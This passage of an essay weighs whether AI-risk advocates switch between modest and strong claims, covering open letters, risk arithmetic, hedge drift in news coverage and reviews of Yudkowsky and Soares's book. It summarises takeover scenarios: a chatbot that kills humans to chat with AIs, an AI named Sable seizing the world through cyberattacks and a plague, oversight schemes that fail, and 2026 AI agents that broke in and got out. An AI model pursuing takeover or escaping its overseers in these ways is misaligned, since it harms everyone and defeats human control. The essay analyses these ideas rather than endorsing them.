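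The signatories of the 2026 letter don't all want the same thing either. In a comment on the *Pacing the Frontier* site, Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race" and says that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down". Ball, quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, says that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Newspaper readers are unlikely to understand "slowdown" to mean faster progress than now.

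Soares, who thinks the letter should have gone further, objected to the phrase "address emerging risks". In a response that thezvi reproduces, he suspected that readers would think of today's security failures, while signatories would mean machines that might replace humanity. Thezvi agreed that the wording was "maximally ambiguous on purpose", but defended it because a clearer demand to be able to stop would have lost many signatures. He was interpreting the letter as an outsider, not speaking for its organisers. The ambiguity also makes it harder to tell from a signature what the signatory supports.

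The size of the agreement is also easy to exaggerate here. Anthropic told CNN that it was glad to see "broad agreement across the field". thezvi quotes a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, which found that about 4% of employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed (1,095 of roughly 26,000). Many of the other 96% may not have seen the letter. They may well agree with it, but nobody has counted how many do. The signatories did include many of the most senior people.

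Within six weeks, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws made a stronger request. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies to set up a pacing agreement immediately and described coordinated pacing as "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe. The lawmakers were speaking for themselves, so their letter isn't evidence that the employees had hidden what they wanted.

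### How much a modest probability can justify

Since the public texts rely on the modest claim, their supporters might reply that it is enough. Soares made a version of this reply in his comments on the 2026 letter. He said that experts disagree over whether AI has "a 2–20% chance or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilization", and that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately.

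He is right about the bridge. If it has a 2% chance of collapsing with 500 people on it, keeping it open would kill ten people on average. Closing it usually means only a detour, so even a small chance of collapse justifies closing most bridges. But if the bridge is the only road to a hospital, the authorities have to ask how many patients would die because they closed it.

The condition for a worthwhile halt, that the fall in risk times the loss must exceed the cost, applies to any other measure too. If a measure removes a fraction r of the risk p, and L and C are again the loss and the cost, it is worthwhile when

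p × r × L > C

A measure that cuts risk by a fifth removes 1 percentage point from a 5% risk and 19 from a 95% risk, so it does 19 times as much good at the higher risk. Rearranging the formula gives the lowest probability that would justify a measure, C / (r × L). The table gives this probability for some invented costs.

| Cost as a share of the loss | Lowest p if the measure removes a fifth of the risk | Lowest p if it removes four-fifths |
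|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | about 0.6% |
| 5% | 25% | about 6% |
| 15% | 75% | about 19% |
| 25% | never worthwhile | about 31% |

Someone who puts the risk at 5% can support the cheapest measure in either column, but none of the others. The modest claim can therefore justify some measures without the strong claim. Repeating that disaster is possible doesn't justify a more expensive measure. Its advocate has to show that disaster is more likely, that the measure works better or that it costs less than people think.

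People also disagree about how much a prohibition would restrict AI development. According to thezvi, the loudest opponents of the 2025 statement don't expect superintelligence within the next few years, so they should expect any reasonable version of the prohibition to have little effect on AI development during that time. Tegmark would let companies go on building tools that people can control, such as systems for drug discovery, and would happily wait 20 years for a safe superintelligence. Ball thinks a real law would ban many of those useful tools too. If he is right, the prohibition belongs much further down the table.

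A measure can also make another disaster more likely. Suppose a ban cuts the risk of extinction from 5% to 4% but raises the risk of a lasting tyranny from 3% to 5%. If the tyranny would be half as bad as extinction, these two effects cancel exactly, not counting the harm from delayed medicines. Advocates and critics of the ban should both include the risks they would rather not discuss.

Preparation is less burdensome, which helps explain why people with very different fears could sign the 2026 letter. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that governments will someday need to slow AI down, and that having the tools ready would then cut the risk of disaster from 30% to 20%. Preparing now removes 1 percentage point of risk overall, as much as cutting a 5% risk by a fifth. Preparing is well worth it if the tools cost little and governments don't misuse them.

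### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

In 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash by counting past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the path of an asteroid. Extinction by AI has no past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and governments can't tell whose judgement to trust because no one has a track record of predicting such events.

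Shapira asked Ball and Tegmark for their p(doom). Ball put the chance that AI takes control of the world and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance that humans lose control at over 90% if companies can go on legally launching whatever they like. They were answering somewhat different questions, since people might lose control and survive, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of about 9,000 to 1. A measure that removed a fifth of the risk would lower it by 0.002 percentage points by Ball's estimate and 18 by Tegmark's.

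Tegmark's number comes partly from a calculation. He said that he and three students had studied a popular proposal for controlling superintelligence, in which AI systems help people oversee more capable ones, and found that it failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. Even if the calculation is right, it covers only one method. Estimating the chance that humanity loses control also requires judging whether companies would rely on that method alone and whether they would stop if it looked like failing, and those judgements are as hard to check as any other p(doom) estimate.

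Very small probabilities are no safer to use. If the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive is 0.01%, as Ball estimates, a measure that removed a fifth of that risk would still save 160,000 lives on average. Tegmark believes self-driving cars could soon save over a million lives a year, so if the measure delayed them by two months, it would cause about as many deaths as it prevented. The answer would change completely if Ball's estimate were ten times too high or too low, and nobody can rule out an error of that size.

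Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they emphasised making society more resilient and were sceptical of attempts to restrict who can build powerful AI.

One answer to them is that governments can't avoid relying on a probability. A government that rejects a measure because nobody knows p acts as though p were too low to justify it. This is true, but it doesn't favour action over inaction, because a government that adopts the measure acts as though p were high enough.

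A government may not need to know the risk precisely. If a measure is worthwhile at any risk above 2.5%, the government needs only good reason to think the risk is higher than that. It doesn't matter whether Soares's experts who say 2–20% or those who say over 90% are closer to the truth, unless the risk is below 2.5%. Their disagreement is decisive, however, for a measure that is worthwhile only above 75%. The unreliability of the estimates is therefore a much stronger objection to a costly prohibition than to monitoring or preparation. Monitoring and preparation are still open to the objection, since Ball's estimate is far below even 2.5%.

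Tegmark would require AI companies to calculate the probability themselves. He pointed out that the builder of a nuclear reactor must show, before starting work, that the risk of a meltdown is less than one in 10,000 years. Reactor builders can do this because engineers can test pumps and valves and calculate what happens when they fail. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no AI company could honestly make a comparable calculation, and a rule requiring one would in effect prohibit superintelligence.

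Ball told Tegmark that aviation regulators don't ask manufacturers to prove that a plane will never crash, but to demonstrate specific things, such as the chemistry of a turbine. He said he would be open to asking AI companies for some guarantees about the testing of their models. A company could meet a standard like that without estimating the probability of extinction. But regulators know which parts of a plane matter because they have studied many crashes. Tegmark wants rules in advance because he thinks the first disaster with superintelligence may leave nobody alive to study it.

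## When different people make the modest and the strong claim

In the invented dinner conversation, Nora made both the modest and the strong claim herself. Suppose she brings her friend Priya to the next dinner. Nora says that AI will probably kill everyone and that Omar should stop paying into his pension. Omar asks why she says "probably". Before Nora can answer, Priya says that surely he agrees a machine much cleverer than us could be dangerous. He does, and Nora tells him again to stop paying into his pension.

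Omar got no better an answer than last time, but neither woman has changed her claim. Nora thinks disaster is likely, and Priya has never put it above 5%. Critics who accuse a whole movement of a motte and bailey are often describing something like this second dinner, where it isn't obvious that anyone is guilty of one.

### The defence that people simply disagree

*Mob and Bailey*, a LessWrong post by the user Screwtape, shows how claims made by two people can be mistaken for one person's motte-and-bailey. It presents the same conversation twice. In the first version, Amy is discussing tautologies with Bob, who is thoughtful in one line and insulting in the next, and seems to switch between a sensible claim and an obnoxious one as it suits him. The second version has the same lines, but Bella says the obnoxious ones. Screwtape thinks Twitter and Facebook often cause this confusion, and advises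 Amy to pick one person, ask what that person believes, and ignore everyone else until they have finished.

A motte-and-bailey pattern can arise without anyone planning it. *Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation* describes twelve hypothetical people on a social network who hold two versions of a bold claim and two versions of a modest one. They formed their opinions more or less independently, so telling them to stop equivocating would not help. A footnote gives a mock assignment to design a bold claim and a modest one for a favourite cause and make sure that the believers in each gather in the same places. An outsider would have trouble telling whether such a crowd had been designed or had formed by accident.

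*Against accusing people of motte and bailey* argues that this difficulty can make a charge against a group impossible to disprove. The post describes a hypothetical group in which some people always make a sensible claim, some always make a crazy one, and some switch between the two. Once a critic has decided that the sensible claim is only the motte, a sensible member can't clear the group's name, because the critic dismisses every sensible statement as the motte. The post also mentions the youth organisations of Finnish political parties, which often make more radical claims than the parties do. Some of this is probably deliberate and some is probably just because the members are young, and outsiders can't tell how much of each there is.

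Screwtape's advice would help Omar find out what each woman thinks, but Priya's remark still took the place of an answer. Some readers of *Mob and Bailey* objected that addressing the behaviour of a group as a whole can be useful. Screwtape replied that an organisation with a clear structure has decision-makers to talk to, and that the confusion is worst in loose groupings such as the supporters of a political party. People who worry about AI are a loose grouping that contains some well-structured organisations, so the charge may need different evidence depending on its target.

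### Shackel's answer

Shackel answers this defence by distinguishing a fallacy from a doctrine. Remarks by different people don't add up to a single fallacious argument. But if people have declared that they hold the same doctrine, a critic can fairly criticise them together when some advance the bailey while others give them cover by defending the motte.

The answer works well for a church with a creed. A preacher might tell his congregation that a line of the creed is literally true, while a theologian tells sceptics that it is only a metaphor. Both recite that line every Sunday, so a sceptic can reasonably ask the church which of them is right.

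People who warn about AI have no such creed. Barnett and colleagues complained that they found no single text that unified the AI safety community. The nearest thing is the one-sentence 2023 statement about the risk of extinction, but it contains only the modest claim, so signing it commits a person only to the motte.

Advocates also give very different numbers. In September 2026, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", while adding that nobody knows how to estimate it. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports this alongside the views of Yudkowsky, who declines to give a percentage and predicts that everyone will die if companies build superhuman AI with present methods. Tegmark puts the chance of losing control above 90% if companies remain free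 to launch what they like.

Researchers who don't campaign about AI are just as divided. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports the spread of answers behind the December 2024 survey's 10% median. A quarter of researchers put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more, with some answers as high as 100%. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

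It is hard to see how people who put the chance of disaster at 5% and at 95% could share a doctrine about how likely it is. Priya's 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Evidence would have to multiply those odds by 361 to bring her up to 95%, but divide them by only about 53 to bring her down to a sceptic's 0.1%. On this measure she is closer to the sceptic than to Nora's more confident friends.

Priya may be closer to Nora's friends on policy. A measure that removes a fixed fraction of the risk does 19 times as much good when the risk is 95% as when it is 5%, but 50 times as much at 5% as at 0.1%. A reader of Hanania's article similarly argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar responses. So Nora and Priya might share the doctrine that the risk is high enough to justify some inexpensive precautions. But Priya can defend that doctrine with her own 5% estimate, without relying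 on anyone else's claims.

Shackel's argument therefore applies to people who all profess the strong claim, if some of them defend only the modest one when challenged, but it doesn't apply to everyone who has signed a warning about AI.

A movement could abuse this by never writing anything down, so it helps to look at how the moderates behave. A commenter on *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* suggested that a sincere moderate should admit, at least when challenged, that other members of the group are saying crazy things, rather than gloss over it for solidarity. The commenter was also suspicious of moderates who benefit too much from extremists they fail to challenge, as in "good cop, bad cop". Another commenter proposed asking the moderate to post "by the way, X is false" where the rest of the group will see it. If he refuses and later shares someone else's post asserting X, he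 probably wasn't very moderate.

Omar could test this at dinner by asking Priya whether she agrees with Nora. If she says, "No, I'd keep the pension," she has merely been unhelpful. If she instead repeats that AI is dangerous, she is defending Nora's advice with a claim that doesn't support it.

Several people in the AI debate have passed the test without being asked. Cooper criticised AI advocates within effective altruism on the movement's own forum, and some reviewers who share Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about AI rejected the thesis of their book. But nobody has a duty to rebut every exaggeration by people who roughly agree with them. Silence is suspicious mainly when someone has been asked directly or is using the bolder claim.

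### How qualifications get lost

A modest claim can also become a bold one as people repeat it. An older LessWrong post, which *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* quotes at length, calls this hedge drift. Someone makes a claim with several qualifications, other people gradually drop the qualifications as they pass it on, and the public ends up hearing the bailey. The post suggests that some authors want this to happen. The bold version spreads while they defend only the motte, which makes them harder to catch than someone who switches between the two claims.

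Within days, two accounts of Hubinger's September 2026 warning gave a shorter time limit than he had. He wrote that "we" earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and that he "personally" put the chance above 10% within the next decade. So he made the modest claim for a group and gave the number only for himself. The body of the L.A. Times article reported his time limit correctly, but the summary at the top changed it to "this decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted him accurately but then restated his estimate as a chance above 10% "by 2030".

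If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be about a 3.4% chance before 2030. On that assumption, moving the deadline to 2030 roughly triples the claimed risk. Hubinger may not think the risk is spread evenly, but he didn't say what these retellings attribute to him. Shendruk was arguing against trusting such figures, so people who reject a claim can exaggerate it too.

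A qualification can get lost even when everyone quotes it correctly. The technologist Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that most non-technical people, including journalists, hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic and assume it is an expert estimate. The word "personally" does little to prevent this. But qualifications aren't always lost. The headline of Scribner (2026), *Here's how AI could kill us all*, kept the "could" and added "if the worst fears come true".

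The best measurements of this sort of drift come from health news. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011. They compared the releases with the journal articles behind them and with 668 related news stories. They graded claims by strength, ranking "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" above "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" and below "drinking wine increases cancer risk". A press release or news story counted as exaggerated if it went beyond the journal article.

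| Type of exaggeration | Press releases exaggerated | News exaggerated when the press release was | News exaggerated when the press release wasn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claiming a cause from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal research to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration was already in the press releases. This doesn't prove that the press releases caused the rest, since exciting research might tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate.

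Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with press releases from 2014 and 2015. The result for causal claims was almost identical, at 82% against 16%, and the result for animal research was similar. The result for advice disappeared. They suspect this was because of their definition of exaggeration, which would have included a press officer's sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate.

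These studies are about health, so their percentages may not carry over to AI. The general lesson probably does, because universities can check their press releases against peer-reviewed articles, while someone posting on X has no such article to check against. Even if each retelling had just an 18% chance of dropping a qualification, only about 45% of qualifications would survive four retellings.

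### Whose job is it to prevent the drift?

The hedge drift post argues that authors who foresee the drift have some duty to prevent it, because anyone who has strong reasons to expect something bad, and could stop it fairly simply, ought to do so. On this view, an author who does nothing is at least close to intellectually dishonest.

The health studies give fairly reassuring evidence that careful authors won't be ignored while careless ones get the headlines. In the 2014 study, 57% of press releases with exaggerated causal claims got some news coverage, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Press releases that included a caveat about a causal claim got coverage more often than those that didn't (69% against 51%), but so few included one that this gap could also be chance. Bratton and colleagues found no significant difference in coverage either, but they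 mention a Dutch study in which exaggerated press releases were about 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

Authors can also become more accurate. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports that overstatement in press releases fell after the earlier research, though something else may have caused the fall.

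The duty is most convincing for words that authors control, such as titles and press releases. The Center for AI Safety could have chosen a headline for its 2023 press release that didn't seem to put extinction from AI "on scale with" nuclear war. The duty is much less convincing for what strangers do later. Hubinger stated his time limit plainly, and it would be unreasonable to expect him to monitor every newspaper summary. But if he saw the 2030 version spreading, found it useful, and pointed to his original wording only when somebody complained, he would be using the advanced motte and bailey that the post describes.

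### *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*

The October 2025 post applies hedge drift to AI and calls the result a "multi-stage motte and bailey". According to the post, MIRI is careful with its wording at its best, but not always, and many others with similar fears rarely are. Their remarks mix with those of optimists, both thoughtful and unthoughtful, and of people on Twitter who have no particular position. The resulting message can be much bolder than anything MIRI wrote.

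The motte in the post's example is, surprisingly, the strong claim. It is the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which few people outside LessWrong would call easy to defend. One bailey is that Yudkowsky's whole way of thinking about the problem is exactly right. The other, which the post says is "not necessarily from the MIRI folk", is that we need a giant regulatory apparatus too bureaucratic to solve the problem. The post concedes that a reader who accepts the book's thesis might reasonably worry about being counted as a supporter of both baileys. It makes the same concession about Ball's objection to the 2025 statement on superintelligence.

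The post compares the problem to one in effective altruism. The movement's leaders may recommend a healthy balance between helping the world and having a life, while newcomers write that living on more than $20,000 a year is "basically murder". A growing movement always has many newcomers. If membership doubles every year, for example, half of the members joined within the past year. Outsiders therefore mostly hear from newcomers, even if the leaders are perfectly careful.

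The post considers two simple responses, letting the motte-and-baileying happen or never doing anything that risks it, and rejects both as "kinda unacceptably bad". The second would presumably rule out most simple public statements. The author thinks that humanity is in serious danger and needs a large change in what politicians consider reasonable. The author also thinks that a few dozen world and company leaders will have to understand the problem clearly, so winning one vote by confusing everybody wouldn't be enough.

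The post asks people who promote a simple statement to say what larger proposal they have in mind, to choose the least harmful one they can, and to make some effort to prevent the drift. It praises MIRI for saying openly that countries should be willing to go to war over illegal data centres. It also asks people who agree with the simple statement but fear where it might lead to cut the promoters some slack, though "not infinite slack".

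These are sensible requests, and an organisation can easily comply with the first. But they mostly address people who were already fairly careful. An advocate who states his own proposal clearly can't do the same for a stranger who wants something more extreme. Ball's fear was partly about how other people would use the statement.

The reader who defended "some mild motte-and-bailey" in the comments would like television to pair the message that a list of popular people oppose building superintelligence with the message that a rogue superintelligence might kill us all. He usually wouldn't explain that some people on the list don't believe the second message, although he thinks it would be a mistake to say falsely that they do. Viewers would naturally assume that the people on the list believe both messages, even though every sentence was true and nobody retreated from the strong claim to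 the modest one.

This is the opposite of what the post asked for. It would also undermine a hopeful argument from another commenter, who thinks we are unlikely to die. That commenter said the two sides needn't be political enemies, because clearer thinking would expose whichever side was wrong. The argument holds only if both sides want viewers to know who believes what.

### When smaller worries borrow the bigger one's authority

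Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Palladium Magazine), makes nearly the reverse complaint. He says that people who fear extinction first called their subject "AI safety", until groups worried about misinformation or biased algorithms took over the name. The original group moved to "AI alignment", and the same thing happened. Yudkowsky then proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism", which nobody could have taken over, but it didn't catch on.

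Landau-Taylor thinks the smaller groups wanted the authority of the larger fear, which had the most sophisticated arguments and the support of eminent scientists. In the usual motte-and-bailey charge, a bold claim gains credibility from one that is easier to defend. Here the people who make the bolder claim have the prestige, and campaigners with more ordinary complaints benefit from it. For example, a legislator might listen to a campaigner against biased hiring software because he has heard that Hinton is worried about "AI safety".

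This is plausible, but Landau-Taylor doesn't name anyone who did it. Someone who wants hiring software to be safe from bias may simply be using "safety" in its ordinary sense. His account does show why a critic can't identify a doctrine by its label. Two people may both call themselves AI safety advocates even though one fears extinction and the other thinks that fear is a silly distraction.

He calls the political strategy of the people he writes about "hopelessly confused", but he distinguishes between them. He says the sharpest of them think an AI takeover is fairly likely to happen soon but consider their followers' confidence unjustified. He compares them to the Apostles, who said that nobody could know when Christ would return, while most of their followers expected it in their own lifetimes. This would be hedge drift within a movement, but he offers no survey or quotations to show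 that the followers are more confident. Elsewhere in the essay he writes that "AI Doomers" believe superintelligence is coming very soon. Quoting that sentence against one of the leaders would be Amy's mistake.

### Evidence against a person, an organisation and a coalition

To show that a particular person used a motte and bailey, a critic needs that person's own words at each stage of the four-part test, in order. Private remarks can help only if they fit one of those stages. Coxon alleged that AI executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Even if he is right, an executive who keeps the strong claim private isn't using it to persuade the public, so this is closer to concealment than to a motte and bailey. As reported, Coxon also doesn't specify which executives he means.

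An organisation can make the strong claim through one person and the modest claim through another, as long as both speak for it. For example, a charity's fundraising email might say that AI will probably kill your children. When a legislator asks for the evidence, the charity's policy director replies that many experts consider AI a serious risk. The next email repeats the original line. The fundraiser and the policy director have each been consistent, but the charity has done everything that Nora did at the first dinner. It is responsible because it approved both messages and could have made them agree. An employee's personal post wouldn't count, which is why Hubinger's "personally" matters. Proving intent would take more evidence, such as a memo that assigns the two messages to different audiences.

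A coalition has no policy director. A critic could show that its members all profess the strong claim, as Shackel's argument requires, or that they agreed on who would say what. Without either, the critic would have to show that members typically answer for one another as Priya does, and a collection of bad examples can't show that. If 10,000 people post about AI risk and 1% of them switch claims, a critic can find 100 real examples, enough for a damning article about the group, even though the other 99% did not switch.

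The critic needs a rate, which they could estimate by taking a random sample of, say, 200 challenges to the strong claim. They could count how often anyone defended it, how often the only reply was the modest claim, and how often people then repeated the strong claim without a new argument. Doing the same for a few other political movements would show whether people who warn about AI are unusual.

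None of the posts that make the charge attempts such a count, and it would be difficult to do well. Sumner and colleagues' coders, using a detailed written protocol, agreed with each other about press releases 91% of the time. Screwtape doubted that more than 70% of people would agree about any particular real-world motte and bailey.

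## When the strong claim is stated and defended openly

Yudkowsky and Soares state the strong claim themselves in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and spend most of the book arguing for it. People who defend the strong claim openly have no obvious need to retreat to a weaker one, so the book's case is the most direct reply to the motte-and-bailey charge.

### The thesis and the steps to it

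The book's thesis is narrower than its title. As Kraus quotes it, the thesis is that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. The authors don't claim to know when this will happen, and they aren't worried about any existing system, but they call the disaster "horribly straightforward".

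Their argument starts from the claim that modern AI systems are "grown, not crafted". Instead of writing a system's behaviour line by line, engineers set up billions of numbers, and an automatic process adjusts them until the system performs well, so nobody can read the numbers and know what the system will do.

They also argue that training a system to succeed makes it behave as if it wants things, in the mundane way that a chess program defends its queen as if it wants to win. Those wants may be far from what its trainers intended. Evolution, for example, favoured people who had surviving children, but it produced people who love ice cream and use contraception. In an example retold by Astral Codex Ten, a company trains a chatbot called Mink to keep users chatting. Once superintelligent, Mink prefers artificial chat partners to human ones, so it kills the humans and talks to other AIs forever.

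On this view, humans would lose a fight with a superintelligence as badly as cavalry from 1825 would lose to a modern army. The superintelligence might think thousands of times faster than humans do, copy itself in minutes and use science that nobody has discovered yet.

They also don't expect a second attempt. They compare the problem to space probes, where engineers may find a defect only after launch; to nuclear reactors, where a reaction can grow too fast for its operators to control; and to computer security, where an intelligent opponent looks for the one case the defenders missed. Because an AI that could kill everyone is in a different position from one that people can test safely, they doubt that success with the safe one would carry over.

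### The separate case for a halt

This argument doesn't yet show that governments should impose a halt, because a halt would also have to work and do more good than harm. Under the proposal described in Alexander's review, leading countries would sign a treaty banning further AI progress, and inspectors would monitor every large collection of GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient training, because such research reduces the number of chips needed each year. If a country refused to comply, the others would bomb its data centres, even if it threatened nuclear war in response. According to Collier, nobody could own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring, while the largest training runs use tens of thousands.

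Alexander thinks this is roughly what the authors' assumptions call for, and that it mostly follows existing practice for nuclear weapons. He never doubted that countries could enforce a ban once they had agreed on one, but he wanted to read more about how to get them to agree. The authors mostly advise engaging in normal politics by protesting, voting and talking to people.

The risk that remains after a halt depends on what people do with the time. The authors expect the ban to last for decades, but Alexander finds only a weak suggestion for how to use them, which is to enhance human intelligence and have the enhanced people work on AI safety. This is a large gap in the case for the policy, though someone who thinks the alternative is certain death may reasonably prefer a halt even without a good plan.

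Collier adds that the chip rules follow from very specific beliefs, such as that the danger will come from a single superintelligence that no other system can monitor or counter. Someone who expects several rival AIs to improve gradually over years would have less reason to want these rules, even if they were just as worried about extinction.

### From an essay in *Time* to a policy of bluntness

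Yudkowsky had made both the strong claim and the policy claim to a mass audience two years before the book. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), he explained why he hadn't signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause. He respected the signatories and thought six months would be better than nothing, but believed the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

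Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down all the large computer clusters that train AI, and he wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. "If we go ahead on this everyone will die," he wrote. In a passage that Futurism quoted, he allowed that people could "in principle" survive creating something much smarter than themselves, given careful preparation and new scientific insights.

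One passage in the essay is close to the opposite of a motte and bailey. Yudkowsky writes that when sane people first hear of the danger and think that maybe we shouldn't build this, they deserve to hear honestly how much it would take to stop it from being built. They already accept the modest claim, so he could have counted them as supporters without making the stronger one.

In May 2024, MIRI (2024) adopted a policy of blunt communication. Its stated objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Its communications manager wrote that several people had advised the organisation to be more diplomatic and not to waste credibility on being weird. MIRI declined, arguing that plenty of other groups already took that approach, that audiences know when someone is manipulating them, and that only the full message would persuade governments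 to do something so drastic.

The same document makes what MIRI calls "a less dramatic request", for an "off-switch", meaning that governments and companies should prepare the controls they would need to halt AI development later. MIRI names the shutdown in its first heading, so anyone who supports only the off-switch can see what MIRI wants next. That disclosure is a defense against the suspicion that the off-switch is a motte with the shutdown as its bailey.

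In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares also answer people who would rather they talked about job losses, terrorists with chatbots or data centres' water use. They reply that listeners notice when someone argues about a problem he considers secondary, and that measures against faked videos wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence. They also doubt there is time to lead the public gradually from the smaller worries to the larger one.

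MIRI's announced policy of candour would make a breach easy to recognise, though it can't prevent one. If someone from MIRI assured a nervous legislator that it only wanted more research, the legislator's staff could quickly find the document.

### Blunt and cautious advocates

Alexander ran into the disagreement over messaging while giving out AI safety grants. He asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of groups with many Harvard graduates or Geoffrey Hinton as a spokesman, and it answered "moral clarity". He writes that most people in the field, including him, put the chance of catastrophe at perhaps 5, 15 or 30%. They want to keep AI companies honest, help the more responsible ones stay in the race, and learn how AI systems come to have goals. MIRI, whose estimate he guesses is 95–99%, thinks this is like wearing a hard hat to protect against an asteroid.

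MIRI has a less flattering explanation for the caution. It wrote in its 2024 policy that many people at other organisations agree with it in private but give the public "the watered-down version of the message". If so, they are concealing the strong claim. But MIRI doesn't name any of them, and Alexander's account suggests that many cautious advocates are less worried than MIRI is. Someone who puts the risk at 15% isn't watering anything down when she says that AI might kill everyone, and she would be exaggerating if she borrowed MIRI's title. Alexander thinks both sides believe what they say, and that each also happens to think its own message is better publicity.

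In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Kelsey Piper compares the two camps to progressive and centrist Democrats and counts herself among the centrists. She reports Yudkowsky's complaint that the centrists tell people AI might well end life on Earth and then ask the companies to accept voluntary audits. He thinks that if a plane has a 50% chance of crashing, you ground it before you call in the engineers. Like Soares's bridge comparison, this one leaves out what people lose while the plane is grounded.

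Neither camp has good evidence that its message works better. Piper says she has no idea who is right about public opinion, and MIRI admits that it is hard to measure the effect of its articles and interviews. Soares describes dinners where other guests brought up AI-assisted terrorism, and an elected official replied that he was more worried about self-improving AI wiping us out. This is encouraging for MIRI, but politicians who have dinner with Soares are probably more interested in superintelligence than most.

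Alexander thinks the book should have spent less time on military strikes, because hostile critics use them to claim that Yudkowsky wants to start a nuclear war. He would have said only that the treaty would follow standard arms control practice. That would probably have upset fewer readers, but it would also have left the book more open to the motte-and-bailey charge, since people might have agreed to something that sounded routine and learned only later that it included bombing. Discussing the strikes so prominently may have been bad publicity, but it is good evidence that the book isn't hiding its policy claim.

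### What the reviewers dispute

Kraus says the book leaves three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat us, and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI.

On alignment, Kraus points out that evolution had no engineers who could stop it, test the results and make corrections. He adds that people might use weaker AI systems to help align stronger ones. The authors answer that an AI clever enough to discover the necessary techniques would be too dangerous to trust. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system capable enough to have useful ideas and well-behaved enough not to kill anyone.

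Kraus's doubts about defeat and about the years before it both draw on the book's central story, in which an AI called Sable takes over the world. Sable succeeds partly because its makers do no real safety testing, and because nobody suspects that an AI is behind the cyberattacks and the plague it causes. The incidents of 2026 support Kraus on the second point, since companies did trace break-ins to their own AI agents. But the authors could reply that the agents still got out.

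Collier's main objection is about fast takeoff, by which she means a sudden leap past human ability. She thinks the book's claim that humanity gets only one attempt depends on fast takeoff, yet the book gives the idea two sentences in the introduction and never defends it. In response to an earlier version of her review, Yudkowsky said that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff.

He may be right that even gradual progress must eventually produce the first AI that could defeat humanity, and that nobody will have tested an AI in that position before. But if each system is only slightly more capable than the one before, a method that controlled the last ten has a better chance of controlling the next. Collier's objection therefore weakens the claim that disaster is nearly certain more than the claim that it might happen.

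Piper thinks the book is plainly right that a superintelligence with its own goals could kill us. Human plans to contain one remind her of five-year-olds plotting to steal cookies. But she thinks the book barely argues for two of its assumptions: that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that just answers questions and has no long-term goals, and that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs. As a result, she says, the book "ends up proving a fair bit less than what it states". She was unsure before reading it whether people could shape an AI's wants well enough to survive, and was still unsure afterward.

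*Resources for Introduction*, another page on the authors' website, says they wrote the book to cover the entire core argument. Piper complains that she had to reconstruct half of that argument, and that few readers will look up the missing steps online.

Alexander makes a similar complaint about the Sable story, which begins when the AI suddenly becomes much cleverer through a fictional technique called parallel scaling. If the authors think something like this is likely, he says, it is their main disagreement with more moderate people and they should have defended it. If they don't, he can't see why it is in the story except to rig the outcome.

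### A weak argument, overconfidence and switching

These reviewers are describing weak arguments and overconfidence, not a motte and bailey. An argument is weak if it gives its conclusion too little support, and a person is overconfident if they are surer of a claim than their evidence justifies. Someone can make either mistake while defending the same claim throughout, whereas a motte and bailey requires them to change the claim they are defending.

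Suppose a reader answers Kraus's three questions by giving an 80% chance that alignment fails, an 80% chance that a misaligned AI could then defeat us, and an 80% chance that nothing people do beforehand prevents this. Multiplying these gives a 51% chance of disaster. To reach 95%, she would need to be about 98% sure of each step. *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a profile in the New York Times, opens with Yudkowsky telling the reporter that AI had a 99.5% chance of killing him, which would require about 99.8% for each step. If the book's arguments justify only 80% for each step, its authors are badly overconfident, but they may still have made the same claim to everyone they met.

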